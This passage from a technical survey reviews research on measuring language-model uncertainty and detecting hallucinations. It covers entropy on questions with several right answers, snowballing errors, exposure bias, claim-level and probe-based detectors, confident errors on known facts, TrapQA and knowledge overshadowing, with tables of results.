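In the sports and business example, some extensions would drift towards one task and some towards the other. Jesson and colleagues also use the extensions to estimate the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the entropy, so the imagined tasks replace the members of an ensemble.

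They first tested the method on artificial numerical tasks, where they could compute the true rate. The estimates followed it closely when the prompt contained few examples, but tended to be too low, particularly with many examples. They then gave Llama-2-7B between 2 and 32 examples of six text-classification tasks. The true rate was unknown for these tasks, so they compared the estimates with the rate the same model implied when given additional real examples. The two matched on all six tasks, but this is weak evidence because the same model produced both.

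Comparing the estimates with actual errors is more informative. Jesson and colleagues set ε to 0.75 for this comparison, which makes the definition much stricter. If two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both are acceptable at ε = 0.05, but only the first is at 0.75. The estimates followed the error rate on tasks about sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, but not on one task about medical questions and two about entailment, where the model did little better than guessing. The method assumes that the model's predictions are close to those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and this assumption failed on these three tasks.

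### Why entropy works when one answer is right

Tomov and colleagues argue more generally that uncertainty scores have succeeded because researchers have mostly tested them on questions with one right answer. Let p be the model's distribution over meanings and p* the true one, which may include several right answers. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p*, the sum of p* ln(p*/p). If only one answer is right, p* is 1 for that answer, and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p(right answer).

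High entropy then guarantees ignorance. If a model spreads its probability over four candidates with an entropy of at least 1.28 nats, none of them, including the right answer, can have a probability above about 0.46. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least 0.77.

Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because a model can be nearly certain of a wrong answer. But such errors greatly increase the average loss, so they must be rare in a model with a low loss. An entropy below 0.198 nats means the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, which gives a loss of at least 3.0. If the average loss is 0.3 and 80% of the questions have an entropy below the threshold, wrong answers can make up at most 0.3/(3.0 × 0.8), or 12.5%, of the low-entropy questions.

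Neither argument holds when several answers may be right. For any prediction p, the true distribution might be exactly p, and then the epistemic uncertainty is 0. But if only the model's least probable answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K, where K is the number of possible answers. Any score that uses only p has the same value in both cases.

An ensemble does not fully solve the problem. If one member always answers "Elsa" and the other always answers "Anna", the epistemic part of the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two members. But if the true distribution is half Elsa and half Anna, the average prediction matches it exactly, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is 0 by Tomov and colleagues' definition.

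### Tests on questions with several right answers

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution over right answers from the number of English Wikipedia passages that give each answer. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle (the three things a fire needs), they found 32 passages for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two existing collections that include questions with more than one answer, and named the new versions MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. Counts from a second large corpus gave similar distributions.

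They tested base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and treated the three models as an ensemble. Their concordance measure works like AUROC, except that it compares questions with higher and lower epistemic uncertainty instead of wrong and right answers. The table gives the range over the tests. TriviaQA is the collection with single answers.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
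|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information in the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on internal values | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Every score did much worse on the questions with several answers, even iterative prompting, which was designed for such questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores fell below 0.5. The true distribution for these questions is spread out, so a model with low entropy is usually further from it.

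The contrast was sharper in larger models. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to the 27-billion-parameter one, semantic entropy's score improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues think that small models often know none of the answers and spread their probability arbitrarily, so high entropy still indicates ignorance. A larger model may have high entropy because it knows several right answers.

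### Wrong distributions and wrong answers

One problem with these tests is that a model can be further from the true distribution than another model and still make fewer errors. A model that always answers "oxygen" when asked to name a component of the fire triangle is never wrong. Tomov and colleagues' formula, which assigns a probability of 0.01 to any right answer missing from the samples, gives it an epistemic uncertainty of about 2.2 nats. A model that answers "fuel" 36% of the time, "heat" 35% and "carbon", which is wrong, 29% has an epistemic uncertainty of only about 1.0 nats.

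The post-trained models gave nearly the same answer every time to most questions, even those with several right answers. When a model keeps repeating one right answer, its entropy is low and its divergence is high, which lowers the concordance even though the model has not hallucinated. The MAQA\* results therefore show that the scores do not measure how well a model reproduces the frequencies of right answers in Wikipedia, but they leave open how well the scores detect false answers to questions with several right answers.

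Other evidence addresses that question more directly. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) had already objected that varied answers can all be adequate. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original collection, found that the AUROC of uncertainty scores fell when questions had several answers, though the models had to list all of them in one response. The AUROC fell less on AmbigQA, where most questions call for a single answer once their meaning is clear.

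Part of the disagreement is about terms, since researchers have no generally accepted definition of uncertainty in language generation, as Agnimo and colleagues note. "Epistemic" can refer to disagreement within an ensemble, sensitivity to a suggested answer or distance from a reference distribution, and a model can score high on one and low on another. The reference distribution is also open to dispute, since Wikipedia may mention one right answer more often only because it is better known. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) still uses MAQA\* to test for ambiguity because the dataset's distributions do not depend on any model's predictions.

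### Can one distribution reveal ignorance?

The output distribution alone cannot identify ignorance. An even split between two answers is ideal if both are equally right, but it puts half the probability on a wrong answer if only one is right. The question can help show which case applies, since "Where was she born?" has one right answer and "Name one princess" has several. The impossibility proof covers only scores that use nothing but the probabilities, so it does not rule out a score that first estimates how many answers a question allows. Tomov and colleagues say the difficulty is not knowing the amount of ambiguity in advance. If we knew that all the candidate answers were equally right, low entropy rather than high would be the warning sign.

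The network trained on internal values could in principle have used such clues, because it received the model's internal state after the model had read the question. It still reached only 0.56 to 0.64 on MAQA\*. However, each round of training used only about 312 questions, and the network was trained to predict the divergence rather than the correctness of an answer.

Another approach is to have the model write several clarified versions of an unclear question and answer each one. Suppose two clarifications of "When did the war end?" refer to different wars, and the model is certain of the date in each case. The entropy of the averaged answers is 0.69, and the average entropy for a single clarification is 0. The ensemble formula again gives a difference of 0.69, but here it measures ambiguity, because the model's answer varies only with the clarification.

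*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) combines clarifications with an ensemble and averages the answers over both. Unclear or incomplete questions lowered accuracy, and sampling five clarifications recovered only part of the loss. Clarification cannot help with the fire triangle question, which is already clear but has three right answers.

Tomov and colleagues conclude that models should learn to represent their uncertainty during training, and point to methods that train a model on joint distributions. For example, the training data could contain two independent answers to each question. People who know someone's birthplace will give the same answer twice, but people who name a princess in *Frozen* may not. A model unsure of a birthplace can then learn to give "Lyon, Lyon" and "Paris, Paris" a probability of 0.5 each, and to give each of the four possible pairs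 of princesses 0.25. A single answer has an entropy of 0.69 in both cases, but the mutual information between the two answers is 0.69 for the birthplace and 0 for the princess.

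## Where errors begin in long answers, and how they spread

In an answer of a few words, most of a model's uncertainty can be about the first token. Longer answers, such as biographies and legal summaries, contain many facts, and the model generates each token based on the text it has already written, including any errors.

Suppose a model has written "She was born in" and gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.3, with the rest spread over other cities. If sampling picks "Lyon", the sentence may continue with "where the Rhône meets the Saône". These words follow naturally from "Lyon" and are true of the city, so they have high probabilities. But those probabilities are conditional on "Lyon" and are not evidence of where she was born.

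### Mean, minimum and product

Suppose nineteen tokens follow "Lyon", each with a probability of 0.98. The product of all twenty probabilities is 0.3 × 0.98¹⁹, or 0.20. The geometric mean, the twentieth root of the product, is 0.92, and the minimum is 0.3. The table compares this answer with three others.

| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.3, then 19 at 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
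| 20 tokens at 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One token at 0.3, then 99 at 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 100 tokens at 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The geometric mean masks the city's low probability, as averaging did with the year in an earlier example. The product falls as the answer gets longer, even if every token is likely. Only the minimum shows the city's low probability in both the short and the long answer.

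The minimum token probability does not reflect how many tokens are uncertain. For example, it is 0.3 whether one token has that lowest probability or ten do. It also drops when the model splits probability between synonyms such as "located" and "situated", and a longer text has more places where this can happen. Taking the minimum over a single claim instead of the whole text reduces this problem, but still does not separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about its wording.

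### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether an early mistake leads a model to make further claims that it can recognise as false. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false factorisation 13 × 745. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

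The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, one on whether a number is prime, one on whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and one on whether a list of flights connects two cities. All the numbers were prime, and none of the senators or connections existed. A model that answered wrongly could therefore support its answer only with a false claim, such as an invented flight. The researchers extracted this claim and asked the same model about it in a new session.

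For the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added an open model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, and repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives averages over the three sets.

| Model | Wrong answers | False claims recognised separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

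The paper's counts give 66%, not 67%, for GPT-3.5 in the first test. In that test, GPT-3.5 recognised 97% of its invented flights as false, but only 37% of its false factorisations. These rates cover only false claims, so a general tendency to reject claims would also raise them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake to the model giving its answer before its explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No". If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, a transformer cannot test whether a large number is prime while computing a single token. The first token is therefore partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it.

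Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question prompts the model to work through it before answering. This reduced the error rate from 60% to 9% for GPT-3.5 and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4, but LLaMA2-70B-chat's error rate stayed at about 67%. When each question combined three smaller ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were wrong more than half the time even with this prompt.

GPT-4 probably gave most of its wrong first tokens a high probability, in which case even the minimum token probability would not have exposed them. Its error rate was 83.4% with greedy decoding and 81.7% with sampling at a temperature of 0.9. If the greedy "Yes" or "No" had typically had a probability of only 0.6, sampling would have reversed about 39% of the answers and lowered the error rate to about 57%. Zhang and colleagues could not check the first-token probabilities directly because they had no access to them.

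### Exposure bias

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied a related problem called exposure bias, a mismatch between how a translation network is trained and how it is used. In standard training, the network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When it translates a new sentence, it predicts each token from its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong.

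Wang and Sennrich trained networks to translate German medical texts into English, then tested the networks on other medical texts and on computing texts, legal texts, the Koran and subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the German sentence. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of the medical translations and 33–35% of the others. One network translated a Koran verse that warns against listening to those who deny the truth into a sentence that would suit a drug leaflet, "Do not drive or use machines".

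To find out why the networks did not recover, the researchers measured the probability of each token in the correct English translation and in a random English medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation's tokens were clearly more probable only at the first few positions. After that, the random sentence's tokens were about as probable. A network that had started an unrelated sentence could therefore finish it with little loss of probability.

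This also explains why searching for more probable translations led to more hallucinations. The share of hallucinations among translations of unfamiliar texts rose from 27–28% with greedy decoding to 37–39% with beam search over 50 partial translations. A wider search keeps more wrong openings, and some of them lead to translations that are more probable overall than the correct one because their later tokens are so probable.

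Wang and Sennrich then used minimum risk training, in which the network samples complete translations and learns to give higher probability to those closer to the reference. This reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar texts from 35% to 29% in one network and from 33% to 26% in another. Most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is at best a partial explanation.

Exposure bias explains why a model builds on a mistake, but not why it makes the first one. In the translation tests, unfamiliar subject matter made the first mistake more likely, while in the snowballing tests the model had to answer before it could work out the answer. Zhang and colleagues consider exposure bias the likely cause of snowballing. They add that published texts rarely preserve a writer's corrections, so pretraining includes few examples of errors being corrected. Unlike the translation tests, their experiments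 also show that a model can produce a false claim even when it has the knowledge to reject it.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of learned associations. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context strengthens the association between that context and the hallucinated output.

### Counting only the alternatives that change a claim

An uncertainty score for a long text has to separate doubtful facts from the many choices that don't affect accuracy. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three reasons why probability may be spread across several tokens: the model may be uncertain about which fact to state next, how to word it, or what the fact is. Only the third kind of uncertainty is relevant to whether the statement is true.

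Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is meant to remove the other two kinds of doubt. At each word, a program takes the ten most probable candidates, including the word that the model chose. It puts each candidate in place of that word, and an entailment model compares the result with the original text. Then

CCP = (total probability of candidates that entail the original) / (total probability of candidates that entail or contradict it).

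Suppose the model writes "She was born in 1958". The table shows the candidates for the last word.

| Candidate | Probability | Relation to "born in 1958" |
|---|---|---|
| "1958" | 0.30 | Same claim |
| "mid-1958" | 0.06 | Entails it |
| "1957" | 0.09 | Contradicts it |
| "1959" | 0.05 | Contradicts it |
| "Lyon" | 0.30 | Neither |
| "France" | 0.20 | Neither |

The probability of "1958" is only 0.30, but CCP is 0.36/0.50, or 0.72. CCP excludes "Lyon" and "France" because they would begin a claim about a place, which could be true whatever the year. If the model had given their probability to "1956" and "1960" instead, CCP would have been 0.36.

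A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' CCP values. Words such as "in" automatically get a value of 1. If the other words in the example also have a CCP of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.28. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the product worked slightly better than the minimum or the average. With ordinary token entropy, however, the highest value in a claim clearly worked better than the average. The product depends on length, but this probably matters less for a single claim, which has only a few words.

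They tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people, written by seven models in four languages. GPT-4 split each biography into claims. For the English texts, a program called FactScore checked each claim against Wikipedia and labelled it as supported or unsupported. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsupported claims.

| Score for each claim | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
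|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

CCP did better than the other scores on every model, but it still ranked many false claims below true ones. Some of these mistakes may come from the labels, which were produced by FactScore, a checker that uses Wikipedia and agreed with human checkers on only 77% of claims. On 100 human-checked claims from Vicuna, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FactScore. CCP may therefore be about as accurate as FactScore, but the sample is too small to establish that it is better.

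All the scores became less accurate as the test included later sentences. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones. Snowballing could also contribute, because an earlier error can make a later one more probable, but the study did not test this.

### Reading the probabilities as a sequence

Whereas CCP uses a fixed formula, *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small network to find patterns in the token probabilities of a complete response. At each position, the network receives the 20 highest log-probabilities and five values calculated from them, such as the rank of the chosen token and the entropy of the alternatives to it. The network processes this series in both directions, averages its internal signals over the 15% of positions where they are strongest, and estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination.

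Shapiro and colleagues count both factual errors and invalid reasoning steps as hallucinations. They trained the network on about 60,000 labelled responses from four types of task, including summarisation and question answering, and tested it on ten. Their main measure is macro-F1, which accounts for both missed hallucinations and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1. The table gives the results for probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B.

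| Detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best classifier using summary statistics of the response | 0.430 |
| Classifier that reads only the text | 0.619 |
| HALT, reading forwards only | 0.600 |
| HALT, reading in both directions | 0.670 |

The large gap between the summary statistics and the full series could come from single improbable tokens, which the series preserves and an average would hide, so it does not show that the order of the probabilities matters. Reading in both directions helps, but HALT must then wait for the complete response. Response length does not seem to explain the result, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

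Shapiro and colleagues fed each test response to Llama and recorded the probability it gave to every token. Most of the responses came from existing collections, so Llama had not written them. A low probability in these tests therefore shows that Llama would have been unlikely to write the token, which is different from low confidence in text it generated itself.

They also ran smaller tests on Llama's own answers and compared HALT with semantic entropy, using scores for the latter from another paper. HALT had a higher AUROC on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages (0.90 versus 0.55), and on summaries of news articles (0.59 versus 0.47), but a lower one on CoQA (0.65 versus 0.78).

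HALT also has to be trained separately for each model. When the detector trained on Llama's probabilities was applied to those of Qwen 2.5-7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above the 0.507 for random guesses in the right proportions.

### Finding the wrong words

HALT gives one score to a whole response and does not locate the error. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors that score each token. The detectors use the text, not the probabilities of the model that wrote it.

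The training texts were mathematical solutions generated by GPT-4o-mini. Four other models marked passages as wrong, and the researchers combined these labels, giving more weight to models that agreed better with a set of reference labels. They then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the combined labels. GPT-5 and o3 provided the labels for the final test, so the results measure agreement with those two models.

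On wrong solutions to a standard set of 500 problems, training raised the smallest detector's F1 score for finding the wrong tokens from 10 to 64 out of 100. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 55. The 8-billion-parameter detector scored only slightly higher than the smallest one, at 65, but it raised fewer false alarms, flagging 1.3% of the tokens in correct solutions compared with 5.2% for the smallest.

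The detectors were less accurate on other types of text. The largest detector scored 49 and 41 on two sets of programming problems, and 41 on mathematical solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding programs to the training data raised the programming scores to 74 and 70. Adding solutions by Gemini raised the score on Gemini's mathematics only to 42.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors for invented names, dates, places and citations. The detectors use a model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token before it produces the next distribution. The simplest detector, a linear probe, multiplies each activation in one layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. This takes so little computation that the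 probe can run while the model writes.

Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the training texts by searching the web for evidence of each entity. A human checker agreed with it on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test with planted errors, the model found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

An invented entity may contain only one wrong token, such as "02" in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues began by training the probe on every token, and therefore gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each entity. This trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in an invented entity and low scores to all the tokens in a real one. An entity's final score is also the highest of its token scores, so the correct tokens around an error don't lower it.

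On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small changes to the model reached 0.90, and semantic entropy adapted to long texts reached 0.71. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but those trained only on short answers did worse on long ones.

### What output probabilities leave out

The probes may have done better because activations contain information that the output distribution lacks. After "She was born in Lyon,", a model may give "France" a probability near 1 whether it learned her birthplace or guessed it. The next-token distribution is almost the same in both cases, but the activations may still differ, and a probe could learn to use the difference.

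Training could also explain the difference, because the probes were trained on labelled errors, while semantic entropy uses no such labels. HALT is also trained on labelled errors but uses only output probabilities, so testing it and the probes on the same answers would help separate the two explanations. Their published scores are not comparable because they come from different tests.

The probes also detected invented entities in text by other models, so they cannot depend only on the writing model's uncertainty. They may respond to names that the reading model does not recognise. The labels could encourage this, because Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as invented if the web search found too little information about it. They may therefore have labelled some real but obscure people as invented.

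Token probabilities also do not show what a model would answer without its earlier text. After GPT-4 had denied that 9677 is prime, it may have given a false factorisation a very high probability, even though it rejected the factor when asked about it alone. Asking about each claim separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their biographies, removes the influence of the earlier error, but it does not help if the model makes the same error again. GPT-4 claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated this false claim when asked about him in a new session.

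## Confident falsehoods: errors that probabilities do not reveal

When a model repeats a false claim in a new session, as GPT-4 did with Willis Smith's college, it probably gives that claim a high probability each time. Such errors do not by themselves show that the probabilities are inaccurate. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.95 each, about 50 will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between about 36 and 64.

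Confident errors contradict calibration only if there are more of them than a calibrated model would make. If a calibrated model would get 50 of the 1,000 answers wrong, and 120 are wrong, the excess is 70. On the medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 had an excess of about 41 errors per 100 confident answers.

The share of errors that are confident cannot replace this count, because it can be high even when a model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a calibrated model gives 900 answers a probability of 0.95 and another 100 a probability of 0.6. It makes about 45 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, so more than half of its errors are confident.

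Researchers have also looked for confident errors about facts that a model can state correctly in another context. Missing knowledge does not explain these errors, so the singleton rate does not predict them.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) searched for confident falsehoods in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It used only questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and in all five samples at a temperature of 0.5.

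They then asked the same questions in two other settings. In one, the user writes like a child who wants help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and includes a few deliberate misspellings. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the difference between that probability and the second most probable token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

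Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. In the child setting, the first-token probability was at least 0.5 for about 20% of the Mistral base model's errors, and at least 0.9 for about 20% of the post-trained version's errors. Certainty on wrong answers was as high for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as for the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly higher.

"Certain" is too strong a word for some of these errors. The paper's examples from base models have first-token probabilities of only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. One of them also seems to be mislabelled as an error. Asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", the usual term in ecology, but the dataset's answer is "biodiversity". The examples from post-trained models are stronger. Mistral gave a probability of 0.99 to an answer naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher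 of a Harry Potter book, although it had named Scholastic in the original setting.

Confident errors were a small share of all answers. On TriviaQA in the child setting, the post-trained Mistral model gave 1,338 wrong answers and 16,512 right ones, an error rate of 7.5%. If 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9, there were about 270 confident errors, or 1.5% of all answers. (The true number may be higher, because the researchers discarded between 10% and 45% of the apparent hallucinations to avoid counting correct answers as wrong.)

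These figures do not establish that the model makes more confident errors than a calibrated model would. If half of the right answers also had a probability of at least 0.9, about 3% of the confident answers would be wrong, which is the error rate expected of a calibrated model whose confident answers have an average probability of 0.97.

The study is better evidence that models make errors on questions they can answer correctly, but a model can pass its knowledge test while still giving a wrong answer some probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a single wrong answer 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, it samples the right answer 94% of the time, so it passes the test 74% of the time. The Alice and Bob setting has another weakness, because it describes Alice as the smarter student and says that Bob, who gives the answers, only needs to pass. A base model that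 continues this text realistically should sometimes make Bob give a wrong answer. The child setting does not have this problem.

The confident errors recurred on the same questions in the two settings more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of questions that produced confident errors in both settings by the number that did so in at least one. For the post-trained Mistral model on TriviaQA, the overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. The model's least certain errors overlapped by 14%.

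Simhi and colleagues also tested three rules for abstaining, which used token probability, the variety of sampled answers and the average log-probability of the samples. The variety rule did worst, but all three missed a considerable share of the errors. This is partly true by definition, since a rule that accepts confident answers must accept confident errors. In the version published in November 2025, they report that existing methods did worse on these errors than on hallucinations in general, and that a new probe-based method did better. *HACK* (2025) found that some methods that worked well on average failed disproportionately on confident errors about known facts.

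If a setting shifts probability to a wrong answer, token probabilities and repeated samples in that setting can both make the answer look reliable. The model's answers disagree only when someone asks the question in another setting. More training text about the fact would probably help less than it does when the model lacks the knowledge, because here the model can already state the fact.

Some errors about known facts look confident only because the right answer's probability is split among several wordings. Suppose a model gives "Mark", "Twain" and "Samuel" a probability of 0.2 each as the first token of an author's name, and "Harte" 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses Bret Harte, although the three tokens that begin names for Mark Twain have a total probability of 0.6. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16–47% of the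 post-trained models' hallucinations, the right answer had substantial probability when the probabilities of its wordings were added together, and this share rose with model size. Grouping samples by meaning could reveal such errors.

### TrapQA: facts known separately but not used together

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong associations can override what a model knows. Its test set, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Two separate questions check whether the model knows how the fact applies to each scientist.

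The researchers turned off web search and other tools. In the table, "low" and "high" refer to the amount of reasoning. A fact counts as known if the model correctly answered the separate question about it.

| Model | All errors | Errors when both facts were known | Share of errors with both facts known | Errors with both profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% | 0.2% |
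| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% | 0% |

Knowing both facts reduced errors in every case but did not eliminate them. Some of the facts counted as known may have been lucky guesses. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with those of the other models.

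Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a model in which a prompt activates two competing patterns from training, one that leads to the right answer and a shortcut that leads to a wrong one. Under their assumptions, if the shortcut is N times as common in training as the other pattern, the wrong answer is at least about N times as probable as the right one. If the shortcut is 20 times as common, the wrong answer gets a probability of about 0.95.

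The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two patterns. If the words "did not formulate" favoured Fermi by 100 to 1, they would outweigh odds of 20 to 1 for Einstein, and Fermi would be five times as probable. Hu and colleagues therefore add a more general version, in which the shortcut wins only if its advantage in frequency outweighs the evidence in the prompt.

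Hu and colleagues have not measured the relevant frequencies, and a simple preference for famous names does not explain the errors. In all eight cases, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. The researchers suggest that the shortcuts are instead associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field.

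TrapQA also has 500 questions about everyday choices, similar to asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the short distance suggests walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so missing facts about the world are unlikely to have caused the errors. Many of the wrong answers are bad advice rather than false statements, so they are hallucinations only in a broad sense.

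If a shortcut dominates, token probabilities should be high for the wrong answer and samples should agree on it. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the scientist questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and did no better when the model knew both facts (0.52). Three detectors that use the model's internal values reached 0.57 to 0.66. Hu and colleagues say the errors were often confident, but a low AUROC does not prove this, because it would also be low if the model were equally unsure of its right and wrong answers. They did not report how confident the larger models were.

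More training text about the scientists should do little to reduce errors where the model already knows both facts. Putting the facts in the prompt worked much better (last column of the table). Checking an answer against both profiles afterwards also worked (AUROC 0.99), but this requires a reliable source.

### When common facts overshadow rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that one part of a prompt can suppress the effect of another, which they called knowledge overshadowing. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea might name Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" has overshadowed "singer".

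In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with pairs of similar statements, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Suppose a model continues "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45%. The relative hallucination rate R is then 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. R is 0 if the model never makes this mistake, and 1 if it continues both phrases with "Year" equally often.

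In their experiments, R increased in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

- the popularity ratio P, the number of training examples of the common statement divided by the number of the rare one;
- the relative length L, the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number of distinguishing tokens, which is 7 if one word out of seven matters;
- the size of the model.

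The formula for popularity is R = α log(P/P₀), where R is the hallucination rate, P is the popularity ratio, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. If R is 0.2 at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 0.4 at 25 to 1, the law predicts 0.6 at 125 to 1. R cannot keep rising this way indefinitely, because a hallucination rate cannot exceed 100%.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models trained from scratch on artificial token sequences, with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. All the training statements counted as true, so errors in the data could not explain the results. They then used the fitted law to predict how often existing models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters would hallucinate after fine-tuning on invented facts. The average relative error was 8%, which is like predicting 54% when the actual rate is 50%.

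This is good evidence for the law in controlled data, but it is much less certain that the law applies to large assistants, for which the paper offers a few examples. GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when the question described the box at length. Also, the finding that larger models do worse comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters.

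These errors could be highly confident. A network that ignores the distinguishing word minimizes its cross-entropy loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its frequency after the shared words. If the common answer is 100 times as frequent as the rare one, the network gives it a probability of about 0.99. This is accurate on average over all such prompts, because the common answer is right 99% of the time, but on the rare prompts it is always wrong. In a test of 100 rare prompts, all 100 answers would be wrong, although the probabilities imply only one error. In a test of all the prompts, the error rate would be no higher than the probabilities imply.

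Sampling would not help either, since ten samples would all give the common answer about 90% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues chose the most consistent of several sampled answers, accuracy on overshadowed facts fell from 20.8% to 16.4% for a Llama 2 model and from 21.6% to 20.8% for a Mistral model.

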